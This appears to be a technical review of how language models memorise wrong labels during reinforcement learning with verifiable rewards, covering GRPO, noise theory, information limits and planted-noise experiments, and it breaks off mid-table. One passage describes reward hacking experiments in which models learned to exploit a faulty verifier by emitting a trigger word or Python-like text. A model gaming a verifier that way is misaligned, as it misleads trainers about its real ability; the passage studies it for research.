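# Memorisation of label noise in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

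## What it means to memorise noise under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each question, a checker scores them against a stored answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making it popular. Some stored answers are wrong, which researchers call label noise, and checkers also make mistakes. A model trained on these mistakes may learn to give the wrong answers to those particular questions without learning anything it can use on others. This is roughly what memorising noise means, but measuring it requires a more precise definition.

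Suppose a training set contains the question "How many positive divisors does 36 have?" The divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 36, so the correct answer is 9. The person who compiled the set counted them in pairs (1 with 36, 2 with 18, 3 with 12, 4 with 9), forgot that 6 pairs with itself, and stored 8. During training, the model writes eight solutions. Five end in 9, two make the same mistake and end in 8, and one counts 6 twice and ends in 10. The checker compares each final answer with the stored 8, so the two solutions that end in 8 get a reward of 1 and the other six, including all five correct ones, get 0. Training then makes the mistake more likely and the correct solutions less likely.

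### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including the reasoning. The *label* is the stored reference answer. The *verifier* is the program, test suite or second model that compares a rollout with the label, and the *reward* is the score it returns, usually 1 or 0.

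The usual algorithm for turning rewards into changes in the model is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper relative of an older method, proximal policy optimisation. The older method trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of all the attempts in the group, the one being scored included. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

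A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the divisor example, the average is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rollout that ends in 8 has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token (word or piece of a word) in a rollout has the same advantage. The update therefore favours the correct steps of a faulty solution that ends in 8 along with its mistake, and discourages the correct steps of the five correct solutions.

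Under this formula, if all eight rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question on that visit. When rewards differ, each rewarded rollout is reinforced more strongly the rarer rewarded rollouts are in its group. A single rewarded rollout out of eight has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whereas each of seven rewarded rollouts has an advantage of only 0.38.

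The update itself works token by token. Write w for the probability of a token under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. Training maximises the average, over tokens and rollouts, of

min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

The *clip* limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With ε at 0.2, for example, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push upwards once its probability has risen by 20% from its starting value. The ratio w equals 1 at the first update, so clipping only takes effect when the trainer makes several updates on the same rollouts, and *DeepSeekMath* made only one. The *KL penalty* (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are) pulls the model back towards a fixed reference, normally the model before training. It resists every large change, including a newly memorised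 answer. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight β of 0.04 and sampled 64 rollouts per question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sampled 16, and their stated objective has no KL term.

An *epoch* is one pass through the training questions. The model writes new rollouts in each epoch, but the labels stay the same. Zhu and Kang trained for three epochs in most of their runs, so each wrong label could affect training three times. Labels are reused far more often when the training set is small. In the scarce-data runs of *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), eight questions filled a batch of 64, so each question appeared eight times per step, or 2,400 times in 300 steps.

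### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

A wrong label, like the stored 8, is a property of the question and stays the same in every epoch. A verifier can also make mistakes when the label is right. It may reject a correct answer (a false negative), as when the label is "1/2" and a string-matching program rejects "0.5", or accept an incorrect one (a false positive).

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) divides such flipped verdicts by cause. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if it depends on the question and the content of the answer. Experimenters have often simulated verifier error as random by flipping verdicts with a fixed probability. Zhu and Kang object that practical verifiers are mostly deterministic rules, which always give the same verdict on the same answer to the same question.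 This is a good objection, and it matters for memorisation because a deterministic mistake recurs every time the model repeats the answer, while a randomly flipped verdict may not recur.

Some experiments flip the verdicts for a whole question and others flip them rollout by rollout, which also affects what the model can learn. Suppose the correct label for the divisor question is 9 and an experimenter inverts all its verdicts. Then 8 and 10 would both earn the reward, and 9 would not. If the inversion persisted across epochs, the model could learn to give any answer except 9.

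The extreme case is a *random reward*, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) define in *Exploration vs Exploitation* as a fair coin toss for each rollout, independent of both question and answer. They prove that the GRPO advantage is then symmetric around zero, so on average no answer is reinforced more than any other.

The difference becomes clear when the model trains on the divisor question for many epochs. With a stored label of 8, every visit on which some rollouts end in 8 and others do not makes 8 more likely, and these increases add up. When coin tosses decide the rewards, answering 8 becomes more likely on some visits and less likely on others. For steps of a fixed size, the net change after n visits grows only with the square root of n, in no particular direction. The model also has nothing to converge on, because even a perfect record of past tosses would not help it predict the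 next one. Verdicts that flip at random for each rollout, at a modest rate, are an intermediate case because they weaken the signal from a correct label without replacing it with a fixed wrong answer.

Rewards assigned by coin toss still change the model, because some rollouts in each batch are rewarded by chance and the update favours them over the rest. Clipping also leaves more room to increase the probability of tokens the model already tends to write. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the clip stops it, while one that starts at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Chen and colleagues calculate that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more deterministic but supplies no meaningful learning signal. A benchmark score can therefore shift after training on random rewards, but the shift is no evidence that the model has memorised a label,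 since there was no label to memorise.

### With the question and without it

A model that answers 8 after training has not necessarily memorised anything. In the example it answered 8 a quarter of the time beforehand. What counts is how much of the final tendency depends on training on that very question, and for this there is a definition from supervised learning, where a network trains directly on pairs of inputs and labels. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, consider a training algorithm 𝒜, a dataset S and its i-th example, with input x_i and label y_i. The amount of label memorisation is

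mem(𝒜, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, for h from 𝒜(S)] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, for h from 𝒜(S without i)]

Here h is the trained model, and the probability is over the randomness of training. The definition carries over to RLVR if both runs start from the same pretrained model and "the classifier predicts y_i" is replaced with "a sampled answer equals the stored wrong label". If the model answers 8 in 70% of samples after training with the divisor question, and in 20% after training without it, the memorised part is 0.5.

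Suppose the second figure were 65%. The model would look just as bad, but the memorised part would be only 0.05. This could happen if the same compiler had forgotten the middle divisor of every square number in the set. The model would learn a false rule from the other questions and apply it to 36 even if it had never trained on 36. It would get 100 wrong for the same reason. The noise is still harmful here, probably more so than before, but the model has generalised the error, which is the opposite of memorising it.

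Memorisation under this definition is not necessarily harmful. Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, had memorisation values of 0.3 or more. Removing those images from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6%. The highly memorised images included both mislabelled and merely unusual ones, and memorising an unusual example helps a model classify similar ones. Memorisation *of noise* refers only to memorising the wrong labels.

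Memorisation in this sense also takes a lot of compute to measure. Feldman and Zhang estimate that leaving out examples one at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000, even at modest precision. They instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70% of the examples, and compared the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. Thousands of RLVR runs on a large language model would be expensive, which may be one reason why researchers in this field use the word more loosely. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, describe models as memorising when their training reward quickly reaches its ceiling and their test scores gain little. This pattern is a reasonable warning sign, but it does not establish what the model would have answered if a given question had been absent from training.

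### What carries over from supervised learning

The modern interest in memorised labels goes back to Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on image datasets whose labels had been replaced with random ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one network reached 100% accuracy on its random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. Another fitted 95.2% of roughly a million random ImageNet labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. In explaining why fitting starts at all, they point out that the random labels are "fixed and consistent across epochs", the same condition that separates a stored 8 from a coin toss. Why networks with so much capacity for noise generalise well on real data is still unresolved, and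 *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still takes the random-label result as a starting point.

A year later Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied the order in which networks learn patterns and noise. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels and measured accuracy on clean held-out images during training. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set and then declined, so the networks learned the simple shared patterns first and the noise afterwards. Some forms of regularisation, especially dropout, slowed the fitting of noise with little harm to learning from real data.

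Neither finding can be applied to RLVR unchanged, because RLVR uses labels differently from supervised training. In supervised training, the label is the target. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the stored label, so every pass pushes that probability up, and pushes hardest when it is lowest. In RLVR, the label is only compared with the answers the model generates. If the model ends in 8 once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight rollouts will contain an 8 on fewer than 1% of visits to the problem, and on all other visits the stored 8 reinforces nothing. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, base their analysis on this condition, calling a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot.

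We also can't assume that the simple-patterns-first result carries over to reinforcement learning. Arpit and colleagues started from random weights and trained their networks on every label, right or wrong, in each epoch. A language model starts fine-tuning with most of its skill in place, and the set of labels it can match, and so be rewarded for, changes as it trains. If training on other questions makes it better at counting divisors, it will answer 8 by mistake less often, and may stop producing the wrong label before that label has had much effect. But a few early rewards for answering 8 could just as easily reinforce the mistake. Experiments are needed to find out which happens.

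Reinforcement learning can still memorise noise. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect objects in mazes and flipped the sign of each object's reward with some probability. The flips stayed the same each time an agent returned to a maze. At a flip probability of one half, there was nothing general to learn. The agents still came close to the maximum training reward when there were few mazes, and earned a good part of it even with 10,000 mazes of the hardest type.

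Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) say in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that the random-label test "does not extend directly" to reinforcement learning. They instead randomised the reward over regions of the state space, keeping the random values fixed for each starting seed. Their agents learned the random reward easily with one training seed, but with 100 seeds they could hardly learn it and followed whatever true signal was left.

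So a learner that is rewarded only after it acts can memorise arbitrary rewards, provided that the rewards stay fixed and there are few enough cases. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because an agent exploring a small maze will eventually reach most of the objects, whereas a language model can sample for a very long time without ever producing a given wrong number.

### Contamination, regurgitation and reward hacking

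Researchers use "memorisation" for other things that happen in the same training runs, and the with-and-without comparison tells most of them apart.

One is recall of pretraining text. If test questions or their answers were in the model's pretraining data, the model may be able to recall the answers before fine-tuning begins. Gupta and Joshi report this for certain Qwen models on a popular mathematics benchmark. Fine-tuning can draw out these answers and raise the score. But the recalled answers are normally correct, and both runs of the comparison start from the same model, so the memorised text is present in both. Leaving a question out of the fine-tuning set does not remove it from the pretraining data.

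The sense of memorisation most familiar from arguments about copyright and privacy is verbatim regurgitation, the word-for-word reproduction of a training document. RLVR offers little opportunity for this, because it uses the label only to compute the reward and reinforces text the model wrote itself. A model may have thoroughly memorised the wrong label that 36 has 8 divisors even though no two of its solutions share a sentence, and a search for copied strings would then find nothing.

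Reward hacking is the most likely source of confusion, since it also begins with an error in the reward and ends with a model that scores well and answers badly. It differs from memorisation because the trick the model learns doesn't depend on particular training examples. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its true accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its solutions with "Certainly!" and continued with mostly correct arithmetic, though its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with a clean verifier. Training lasted a single epoch, so no sum was repeated for the model to memorise. The trick worked on sums the model had never seen,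 and removing any one sum from the training set would have made practically no difference.

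## Theory: which wrong labels can be learned, and how many

Yang and colleagues call a wrong label active if it is *rollout-feasible*, meaning that the policy gives it a probability above zero, and inactive otherwise. Taken strictly, this definition makes every wrong label active, because a language model gives at least a minute probability to any string it can write. In practice, whether a label is active depends on how its probability compares with the number of answers the model will sample.

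In the divisor example, the stored label 8 is active because the model's solutions end in 8 a quarter of the time. Mistyping 9 as 98 would produce an equally wrong label, but the model's solutions would almost never end in 98. The dangerous errors in an answer key are therefore those that match mistakes the model already tends to make.

### The chance of a first reward

Let p be the probability that a rollout ends in the wrong label, and let G be the number of rollouts the model writes on each visit to the question. The chance that at least one rollout in a visit matches the label is 1 − (1 − p)^G. If p = 0.001 and G = 8, the chance of at least one match rises from about 0.8% on a single visit to 33% over 50 epochs, or 400 rollouts, as long as p stays the same.

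The table gives this chance for other starting probabilities, with eight rollouts per visit. The last column is for 2,400 visits, the number each question received in the scarce-data runs of Rahman and colleagues.

| Probability of the wrong label | 1 visit | 3 visits | 50 visits | 2,400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 21% | 98% | over 99.9% |
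| 0.001 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.24% | 3.9% | 85% |

Suppose a training set has 1,000 wrong labels: 300 common mistakes (p = 0.1), 300 rare ones (p = 0.001) and 400 typing errors that the model never reproduces. About 283 of these labels will have earned at least one reward after three epochs, and about 399 after 50. Longer training allows more of the rare mistakes to earn a reward, but the typing errors only waste rollouts. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Gupta and Joshi describe, avoids some of this waste by filtering out groups in which every rollout received the same reward.

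A single match has a surprisingly large effect. If one rollout in eight matches the label, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, whereas with no match all the advantages are zero. We can model the total effect by treating "ends in the label" as a single choice whose log-odds training can adjust. If k of the G rollouts match, the update raises these log-odds in proportion to √(k(G − k))/G, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is 0.33 for one match in eight and 0.5 for four, so a single match has two-thirds the effect of an even split. This is partly because GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation. Without that division, as in the variant called Dr. GRPO, the values would be 0.11 and 0.25, and a single match would have less than half the effect of an even split.

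The average push over many visits is still small for a rare label, because most visits produce no match. It is roughly p√(G − 1), or 0.0026 for a label with a probability of 0.001. Supervised training on the same label would give a push of 1 − p, or 0.999, on every visit, nearly 400 times as much.

Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, reach the same proportionality to p in speech recognition. They trained a speech recogniser on transcripts written by another model, and rewarded each rollout according to how closely its words agreed with the transcript. If the transcript has one wrong word and every rollout has the right one, every rollout's reward falls by the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels the drop. The model can still learn from the rest of the transcript, which is an advantage of graded rewards. When the reward is 0 or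 1 for a final answer, the model learns nothing from an example whose wrong label is inactive.

Kumar and colleagues call this mechanism "self-limiting rather than self-correcting", because a rollout that contains the wrong word still earns a higher reward. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong words appeared in 10% to 30% of the rollouts. Afterwards, the recogniser repeated 68% of the wrong words in recordings whose transcript had a single error, and 27% where the transcript had eleven or more. These figures probably include both memorised errors and mishearings that the recogniser could have learned from other recordings, but they suggest that the filter lets many wrong words through once p reaches tens of per cent.

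Experimenters cannot ensure that wrong labels will be active by writing them in advance. Yang and colleagues calculate that with 400 wrong labels, each of which the model produces half the time, the chance that every label appears at least once in its group of eight answers is only about 21%. They therefore chose their active labels during training, from wrong answers the model was giving at the time. Labels chosen this way can change as the model's mistakes change, whereas an error in a real answer key is fixed. Rahman and colleagues used the model's most frequent wrong answer, which resembles a real error more closely if the model and whoever compiled the answer key tend to make the same mistakes.

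### Learning, drift and collapse

The chance of a first reward is not enough to predict where training ends up. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models this by treating each question as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The arms are the few recurring lines of reasoning that the model uses on the question, some correct and some not. Let b be the total probability of the incorrect ones. The verifier accepts correct answers at one rate (the true positive rate, TPR) and incorrect answers at another (the false positive rate, FPR). Youden's index J is the difference, TPR − FPR. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that ignores correctness and −1 for one that rejects every correct answer and accepts every incorrect one.

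Gupta and Joshi show in two lines why J matters. On average a wrong answer earns a reward of FPR and a correct one earns FPR + J. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the part common to both and leaves a gap of J between them. Dividing by the standard deviation σ of the rewards turns the gap into J/σ. For small steps and large groups, Rad and colleagues obtain in the simplest case, with one correct and one incorrect arm,

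db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [b(1 − b)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out, and if it is below 0 they take over. At exactly 0 there is no systematic change. The factor b(1 − b) makes progress slow when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and stops it altogether at b = 0 and b = 1. An answer with no probability at all can never gain any, which is the strict version of an inactive label.

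Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems for two epochs, flipping the verifier's verdict on each rollout independently at chosen rates. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training, 20.8% after training with a perfect verifier, 13.4% after training at J = 0, and 0.16% after training at J = −0.1.

The equation predicts the right direction of change in all three cases, but not the right speed. If we put in the average accuracy, the initial drive at J = −0.1 is only about a fifteenth as strong as with a perfect verifier, yet the model lost nearly all its ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers, which exceed the length limit and score zero. That would make the effective J even lower.

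The speed also depends on the type of error, through σ. With J at 0.3, a verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers gives few rewards, so σ is small and the push is strong. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives a larger σ and a weaker push. The validation scores agree with this, at 16.0% for the first verifier and 14.6% for the second. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their result about late training, where errors disappear faster if the verifier never rejects a correct answer. But that result would favour the second verifier, and the models were far from the end of learning.

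A more important limitation for memorisation is that the experiment's flips were independent for each rollout, unlike the errors that a stored wrong answer causes.

### J for a single question

Rad and colleagues define J separately for each question, though all questions in their experiments share the same J. With an answer key that has some wrong labels, J varies from question to question. What follows is an inference from their theory to that case.

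| Question | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | all | none | 1 |
| Inactive wrong label | none | none | 0 |
| The divisor question with 8 stored | none | two in three | −0.67 |
| All verdicts inverted | none | all | −1 |

In the divisor example the model wrote three wrong solutions, two ending in 8 and one in 10, so the verifier accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Suppose that 30% of the questions in a training set are like this and the rest have correct labels. The average J is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The model would learn at full speed on the correctly labelled questions and be trained towards wrong answers on the others, though a trainer who looked only at the average would expect slower learning on every question.

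J also changes during training. As the model comes to prefer 8 to 10, a larger share of its wrong answers matches the label, and J on that question falls towards −1. It is simpler to look at the question from the verifier's side: a program that compares answers with a stored 8 is a perfect verifier for the answer 8. The equation for J = 1 then applies, with 8 taking the place of the correct answer, and the probability p of the wrong label grows as

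dp/dt = η · [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

So if each question developed on its own, the model would learn an active wrong label exactly as fast as a correct label with the same starting probability. Solving the equation shows that a wrong label starting at 0.01 takes about 8.5 times as many steps to reach a probability of one half as a label starting at 0.25, and one starting at 0.001 takes about 27 times as many. With groups of eight instead of very large groups, the label starting at 0.001 would take roughly six times longer still, because on most visits to the question no sampled answer would match it.

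Rad and colleagues also derive that, among accepted answers, the line of reasoning that is most common at the start tends to displace the others. Among rejected answers, the probabilities become more equal, with the most common answer's falling fastest. When the label is wrong, that answer will often be the correct one. In the divisor example, five times as many rollouts lower the probability of 9 as lower the probability of 10.

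There is some evidence that average J is not enough to predict whether training will fail. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the trainer flipped every verdict on 30% of the questions. Average J was 0.4, at which the theory predicts only slower learning. But they also report that Qwen2.5-7B lost less than four points on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of the questions flipped. If the models learned each question independently, flipped verdicts would do similar damage to both, so learning on one question must be linked to learning on others.

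### Help from other questions

The link is that all questions share the same network. An update that improves the counting of divisors on a correctly labelled question changes the weights, and these weights also produce the answer to the question with the stored 8. Yang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the competition between the correct answer y* and the wrong label ỹ on a mislabelled question. They follow the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities,

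L = log( p(y*) / p(ỹ) )

which rises when the model moves towards the correct answer and falls when it moves towards the wrong label.

The *coupling* between two questions measures how much one helps the other in training. It is the inner product of their gradients, where a question's gradient is the direction in weight space that increases the log-probability of its correct answer fastest. If the two gradients point roughly the same way, training on the first question also helps with the second. The theorem assumes that the average coupling, over pairs of one clean and one mislabelled question, is at least some positive number γ.

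Let ρ be the noise rate, and let G_c and G_n be the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled questions. Yang and colleagues set the average change in L per step proportional to

γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

The first term is the help from clean questions and the second is the pull of the wrong labels. The two balance at a *critical noise rate* of

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the advantages are equally large on both kinds of question. The critical rate ρ_c is then 0.5/1.5, or one third. With 20% of the labels wrong, the change is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.2, so the model shifts towards the correct answers even on mislabelled questions. With half the labels wrong, the change is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the model shifts towards the wrong labels on those questions. If γ is 0.1, the critical rate is about 9%. By the theorem, with enough rollouts per question, chance fluctuations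 will probably not reverse either outcome.

A companion theorem covers noise rates above ρ_c, where L falls without limit and the wrong label eventually dominates. Together, the two theorems give a simple explanation of why moderate noise might do little harm and heavier noise a lot, but several of their assumptions are doubtful.

The most serious problem is the formula for the change in L, which Yang and colleagues assume without deriving. In their own equation for a single step, the mislabelled question's own advantages are not scaled by the noise rate, but in the formula above they are multiplied by ρ. That factor would make sense if mislabelled questions reinforced each other's errors. This can happen when the errors have a common cause, as with the forgotten middle divisors of square numbers, but then the model is learning a false rule. If the errors are unrelated, training on the wrong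 answer to one question does not make the wrong answer to another more likely.

For unrelated errors, it would be better to compare the push a question gets from its own label, once per epoch, with the many weaker pushes it gets from the clean questions. The number of clean questions would then matter as well as their share. In a training set of eight questions, at most seven others can counteract a wrong label, compared with thousands in a set of 8,000. This would fit the maze experiments of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, whose agents memorised random rewards most completely when there were few mazes, although other explanations are possible.

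A positive average coupling also doesn't guarantee that the coupling is positive for every question. Even if the average is high, a mislabelled geometry problem may get little help from a training set full of algebra. The theorem also assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. This holds for the divisor question, where 9 leads 8 by five to two, but it fails on any hard question where the wrong label is the model's most likely answer. An active wrong label is most likely to be rewarded early on these hard questions.

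The theorem also assumes that G_c and G_n stay constant. When the model answers a clean question correctly in four of eight rollouts, the average size of the advantages is 1. At seven of eight it is 0.66, and at eight of eight it is zero, because every rollout gets the same reward. The clean questions therefore help less as the model masters them. If G_c falls to 0.1 while G_n stays at 1, the critical rate in the first example drops from 33% to about 5%. On this account, a noise rate that is harmless in the first epochs can become harmful later without any change in the data. Yang and colleagues sensibly limit the theorem to early training, but this means a trainer can't use it to decide when to stop.

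The evidence also leaves γ unmeasured. It consists of accuracy curves from runs with half the labels wrong, in which accuracy on mislabelled questions rises at first. Under the formula, this can happen only if γG_c is larger than G_n, which would mean that the clean questions influence a mislabelled one more than the wrong labels do. That may be true, but accuracy would also rise early if the formula overestimated the effect of wrong labels. The early rise therefore confirms that the questions help each other, but it doesn't confirm the critical rate.

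According to Yang and colleagues, the KL penalty changes the numerator of the critical rate to γG_c − βΔ, where β is the weight of the penalty and Δ is the log-ratio of the correct answer to the wrong label under the reference model. If the reference model gives the correct answer the higher probability, Δ is positive and the penalty lowers the noise rate that training can tolerate. This seems wrong, because the penalty pulls the model back towards the reference and so should protect the correct answer in that case.

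The derivation starts from the difference between the current policy and the reference but ends with a term that contains only the reference. Rad and colleagues keep the difference, and their penalty starts at zero and grows as the model moves away from the reference in either direction. With their penalty, the probability of a wrong label settles between its starting value and 1 for any positive β, though it may be very close to 1 if the penalty is weak.

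### Why random rewards have no direction

When a coin toss decides each reward, the coupling between questions has nothing to transmit. The basic policy gradient multiplies the reward r of a rollout y by the gradient of its log-probability. If r is independent of y, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[r · ∇log π(y)] = E[r] · E[∇log π(y)] = 0

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 before and after any change to the weights, so an update can't raise them all. More intuitively, as Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out, all policies are equally good under random rewards, so no change to the weights leads to a better one.

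Oertell and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms. Two methods that follow the true policy gradient closely kept the model's accuracy flat, as they should. GRPO and proximal policy optimisation changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO pushed the policy towards whichever option it preferred at the start. They attribute such effects to shortcuts like clipping and normalisation.

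Chen and colleagues' proof that coin tosses favour no answer on average already covers GRPO's normalised advantages. The expected gradient of the first update on a fresh batch is therefore zero, so normalisation alone probably doesn't cause bias. Any bias has to enter in later updates on the same rollouts, once clipping blocks some changes but not others.

Even when the expected gradient is zero, a model can drift because each run updates on a finite sample, whose gradient usually differs from the expected one. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The fluctuations are proportional in size to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the number of rollouts per question, so quadrupling G would halve them. They also shrink as an answer's probability approaches 0 or 1. A random reward and an inactive wrong label both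 have J = 0, but only the random reward causes this drift, and the inactive label leaves the model unchanged on that question.

The zero-gradient argument holds only if the random draw is repeated each time training visits an example, so it does not apply to a wrong label drawn at random once and then stored.

### How many bits a reward carries

The small amount of information in each reward also seems to limit memorisation, whatever the labels are. A reward of 0 or 1 can carry at most one *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, while a supervised target can carry some information in every token. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) estimates that when rollouts are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised training.

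The estimate helped explain a result from Thinking Machines on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even the smallest version, with about 3 million trainable parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model, did as well as training the whole network. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, and so received at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger project, trained on 5.3 million rollouts, or at most 5.3 million bits.

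In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. Morris and colleagues give the information in k rollouts as k · H, where H is the *entropy* of the reward, a measure of how unpredictable it is. H reaches 1 bit only when the chance of a reward is 0.5. It falls to 0.81 bits when the chance is 0.25 and to 0.011 bits when it is 0.001.

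Even this little information may be enough to teach a model hundreds of wrong answers, because memorising a label that the model already produces takes very little. Picking out an answer with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. That is 2 bits for the stored 8, which has a probability of one in four, and about 10 bits for an answer with a probability of one in a thousand.

In a training set of 8,000 questions, 800 of them with active wrong labels, memorising all 800 wrong labels would take between 1,600 and 8,000 bits if the model assigns them probabilities between 0.25 and 0.001. Three epochs with eight rollouts per question produce 192,000 rollouts, and so up to 192,000 bits, which means that the total amount of information needed does not prevent the model from memorising them all.

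The total is a poor guide, though, because the rewards on one question carry no information about an unrelated error on another, so each label must be learned from the rewards for its own question. In three epochs the divisor question receives 24 rewards, which carry about 19 bits at the starting probabilities, far more than the 2 needed to learn its label. A label with a probability of 0.001 needs 10 bits but receives on average only about 0.3 in three epochs and 4.6 in fifty. The information also arrives unevenly, since hundreds of rollouts may provide almost none before a single match provides all 10 bits.

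The small number of bits per rollout makes learning rare labels slow and dependent on chance, but it does not rule out memorisation, and training for many epochs loosens the limit further. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post about 60 small training runs, reports a similar pattern for memorising one random value out of N. The number of episodes needed did not depend on N for the supervised learner, but grew in proportion to N for the learner with a yes-or-no reward.

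*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, uses much the same reasoning to explain why reinforcement learning works so well on language models. It argues that a few bits of information are enough when the desired behaviour is already close to what the pretrained model does. Active wrong labels are also close to what the model already does, so they can be learned from a few bits just as useful skills can.

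Morris and colleagues offer a second explanation, that features connected with the reward accumulate over repeated sampling while irrelevant ones cancel out. On a mislabelled question, however, the wrong answer is the feature most closely connected with the reward, so repeated sampling isolates it just as efficiently.

The last limit is how much the trained parameters can store. *Local Redundancy* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for large GPT-type models. At that rate, even Thinking Machines' smallest LoRA could hold about 6 million bits, several hundred times what the 800 wrong labels require. The 13 parameters trained by Morris and colleagues occupy 208 bits in total, enough for at most about a hundred labels at 2 bits each. A network in which only those parameters can change can't memorise 800 unrelated errors, though it could still learn a false rule that produces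 many errors.

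## Experiments that plant wrong answers in the training data

The most direct way to study the effect of wrong labels is to add them deliberately to a training set with a trusted answer key. An experimenter replaces the answers to a chosen share ρ of the questions, then compares a model trained on the altered key with one trained on the original. Four groups have run this experiment or a similar one, mostly with mathematics problems, and their conclusions appear to conflict. One group reports strong robustness to noise, while another group's paper calls noisy data "destructive" in its title.

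In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) inverted the verifier's output on a share of the questions, so that only wrong answers to those questions were rewarded. They did not change the answer key. They trained with proximal policy optimisation, GRPO's predecessor, and used no KL penalty.

The other groups used GRPO and replaced the labels themselves. Rahman and colleagues sampled 96 answers to each chosen question from the model they were about to train, and used the most frequent answer that the verifier rejected as the new label. They tested Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Zhu and Kang used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as labels to train the same model. Yang and colleagues planted inactive labels (strings the model was unlikely to write) in some runs and active labels in others.

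| | Lv and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | inverted verdicts | the model's most frequent wrong answer | a wrong answer by the model | improbable strings, or current wrong answers |
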